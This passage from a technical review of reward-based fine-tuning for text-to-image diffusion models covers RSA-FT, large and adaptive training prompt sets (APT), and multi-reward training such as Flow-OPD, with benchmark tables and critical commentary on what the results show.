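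During one kind of training run, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2, PickScores and ImageReward scores tended to be lower when the reward fell more sharply around the images (correlations of −0.80 and −0.67). This fits the proposed explanation but doesn't prove it, because sharpness and over-optimisation could both increase as training goes on without one causing the other.

They then added RSA-FT to several gradient methods, all with HPSv2 as the reward. DRaFT-LV is a version of DRaFT, and DRTune is a later method of the same kind. The table shows DrawBench scores without and with RSA-FT.

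| Model and method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (base) | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
| with DRaFT-LV | 25.59 → 26.67 | 20.96 → 21.12 | −0.062 → 0.035 |
| with AlignProp | 25.12 → 29.59 | 20.98 → 21.51 | −0.033 → 0.268 |
| with ReFL | 31.08 → 31.67 | 21.57 → 21.70 | 0.536 → 0.671 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (base) | 28.77 | 22.45 | 0.914 |
| with ReFL | 29.45 → 29.81 | 22.38 → 22.51 | 0.921 → 0.953 |
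| with DRTune | 29.48 → 29.89 | 22.41 → 22.61 | 0.914 → 0.979 |

RSA-FT raised every score, including those that didn't serve as the reward. Four of the five ordinary runs in the table had a slightly lower PickScore than their base model, and RSA-FT reversed all four losses. But most of the improvements on Stable Diffusion 3 were small, and on a second set of prompts, RSA-FT only brought its PickScore back to about the base level.

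HPSv2.1 rose in every case with RSA-FT, and by more than four points with AlignProp. It should have fallen or stayed the same if RSA-FT only kept the model away from undeserved high scores, so RSA-FT must also have made training more effective. That may account for some of the gain on the other measures. RSA-FT also needs an extra gradient calculation at each step, so it uses more computation for the same number of steps.

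In a small study, 17 people compared images made with and without RSA-FT on two larger models. They preferred RSA-FT's images for appearance in 57% to 65% of comparisons, and for matching the prompt in 57% to 68%. Kim and Sim describe this as supporting evidence only. Like other gradient methods, RSA-FT can't work directly with GenEval's rules.

### The training prompts

Early experiments used few prompts, such as the 45 animal names in DDPO's aesthetic task and the single prompt per model in DPOK. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues trained on millions. Because DDPO's running average of the reward for each prompt is impractical at that scale, they compared each image's reward with the average for its whole batch.

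One of their experiments used over a million prompts that paired objects from 450 classes with phrases such as "next to" and "beside". The reward was an object detector's average confidence that both objects were present. The score rose from 0.094 to 0.221 on these classes and from 0.102 to 0.231 on classes held back from training, a retained share of about 100%. Zhang and Liu found a retained share of 68% for positions after training on 60 classes. The larger number of classes may have helped, but the task was also easier because the reward didn't check where the objects were.

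A large set of prompts can still concentrate on things the model already does well. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, let the model's failures determine what it trains on next. PromptRL varies the wording of a fixed set of requests by training a rewriter, whereas APT changes the requests themselves. Before training, language models write 2,609 test prompts, each with up to ten points to check. Training then repeats these steps:

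1. The image model draws images for 120 of the test prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini checks each point.
2. GPT-5.4 looks for patterns in the failures, such as miscounting or misspelt signs.
3. It writes 480 new training prompts, most of them about the weak skills and some about skills the model already has.
4. The image model trains on these for 20 steps. The reward is the share of points that each image satisfies.

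Experts had written the comparison prompts for the image model Lens. Both versions used the same number of prompts and computed the reward in the same way. The figures below are averages over five benchmarks, which cover short and long prompts and text in images. The team did not use any of these benchmarks to write training prompts.

| Base model | No fine-tuning | Expert prompts | APT |
|---|---|---|---|
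| Lens | 57.1 | 68.6 | 71.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 48.3 | 55.9 | 57.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 47.1 | 52.3 | 57.8 |
| LongCat-Image | 55.9 | 64.1 | 67.7 |

APT had the highest average for all four models, but the expert prompts already gave about half of APT's gain for FLUX.1-dev and 69% to 81% for the others. Broad prompts with detailed checks seem to matter more than constant adaptation. When the team stopped retesting Lens after each round, its average fell by only 0.9 points. APT also beat the expert prompts by about one point on both GenEval and GenEval 2 when the team trained Janus-Pro with GRPO.

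A further experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of narrow prompts. Zhang, Wei and colleagues replaced APT's test prompts with GenEval's and left the rest of the process unchanged, so GPT-5.4 based its new training prompts only on GenEval failures.

| Model and source of the test prompts | GenEval | GenEval 2 | DPG-Bench | Text in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens (base) | 0.702 | 29.1 | 85.9 | 0.480 |
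| Lens, GenEval | 0.887 | 41.4 | 84.2 | 0.674 |
| Lens, APT | 0.859 | 50.7 | 87.9 | 0.795 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (base) | 0.684 | 17.6 | 83.7 | 0.312 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.692 | 17.4 | 79.0 | 0.458 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, APT | 0.763 | 29.5 | 86.5 | 0.569 |

With GenEval as the guide, Lens scored higher on GenEval than it did with APT's own prompts, but lower on every other measure in the table. Both Lens and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored below their base models on DPG-Bench's long descriptions. GenEval's detector gave no reward here, unlike in Tan and colleagues' comparison, so narrow prompts can evidently do damage by themselves. The Lens result is more reliable, because Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium barely improved even on GenEval, which suggests that something else may have gone wrong in that run.

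Prompts written for one model don't always suit another. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.751 on GenEval with its own APT prompts but only 0.679 with those written for Lens. But for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and LongCat-Image, prompts written for FLUX.1-dev worked almost as well on GenEval as prompts written for them. These comparisons all come from APT's developers and rely on automatic judges.

### Several skills in one model

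A model trained for one skill may lose others, so training it for several is an obvious remedy. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues trained one model on ImageReward, their two-object reward and a reward for drawing people with an even range of skin tones, using prompts from each task in turn in every round. Compared with models trained on a single reward, it kept 84% of the gain on ImageReward, 66% on the two-object reward and 77% on skin tones. It also avoided the worst side effects of single-reward training. Training only on ImageReward had made the range of skin tones less even than the base model's, and training only on skin tones had lowered the ImageReward score.

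In *Flow-OPD*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had less success when they added rewards to Flow-GRPO one after another. They started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and their rewards included DeQA, a score for image quality.

| Rewards | GenEval | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| GenEval | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| GenEval and text | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| GenEval, text and PickScore | 0.82 | 0.86 |
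| GenEval, text, PickScore and DeQA | 0.73 | 0.83 |

By the end, the model had kept only about a third of its original gain on GenEval and three quarters of its gain on text. Fang and colleagues blame conflicting updates to the shared weights, since a change that makes a picture more attractive may also disturb the layout. The first step fits this less well, because training on GenEval alone raised text accuracy by six points. The scale of the rewards can also cause trouble. If one reward varies much more than another within a group, it dominates their sum. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of GRPO methods, describe a remedy called Multi-GRPO, which computes the advantage for each reward separately and then takes a weighted sum:

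$$\hat A_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\hat A_i^{(k)}$$

Fang and colleagues' own solution is to train a separate teacher for each skill with Flow-GRPO and then teach all the skills to one student. The student begins either as a merger of the teachers' weights or by training on their images. It then generates images itself, and at each denoising step it learns from the teacher responsible for that kind of prompt. The training minimises

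$$w_t\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-v_{\mathrm{teacher}}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

where the $v$ terms are the two models' predicted velocities and $w_t$ depends on the noise. This has the same form as Flow-GRPO's KL penalty, except that it pulls the student towards a fine-tuned teacher instead of the base model. The student gets guidance at every step, where GRPO has only one score for the finished image. Another teacher, not tied to any task, helps to preserve image quality on all prompts.

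The student reached 0.92 on GenEval and 0.94 on text, and Fang and colleagues report an overall improvement of about ten points over ordinary GRPO with mixed rewards. Its teachers trained on those same tasks, so the scores show that one model can hold both skills, but not that either skill carries over to new prompts. If a teacher depends on GenEval's templates, the student will probably learn the same dependence. The method also requires training every teacher before the student, so counting only the student's training steps would understate the training required.
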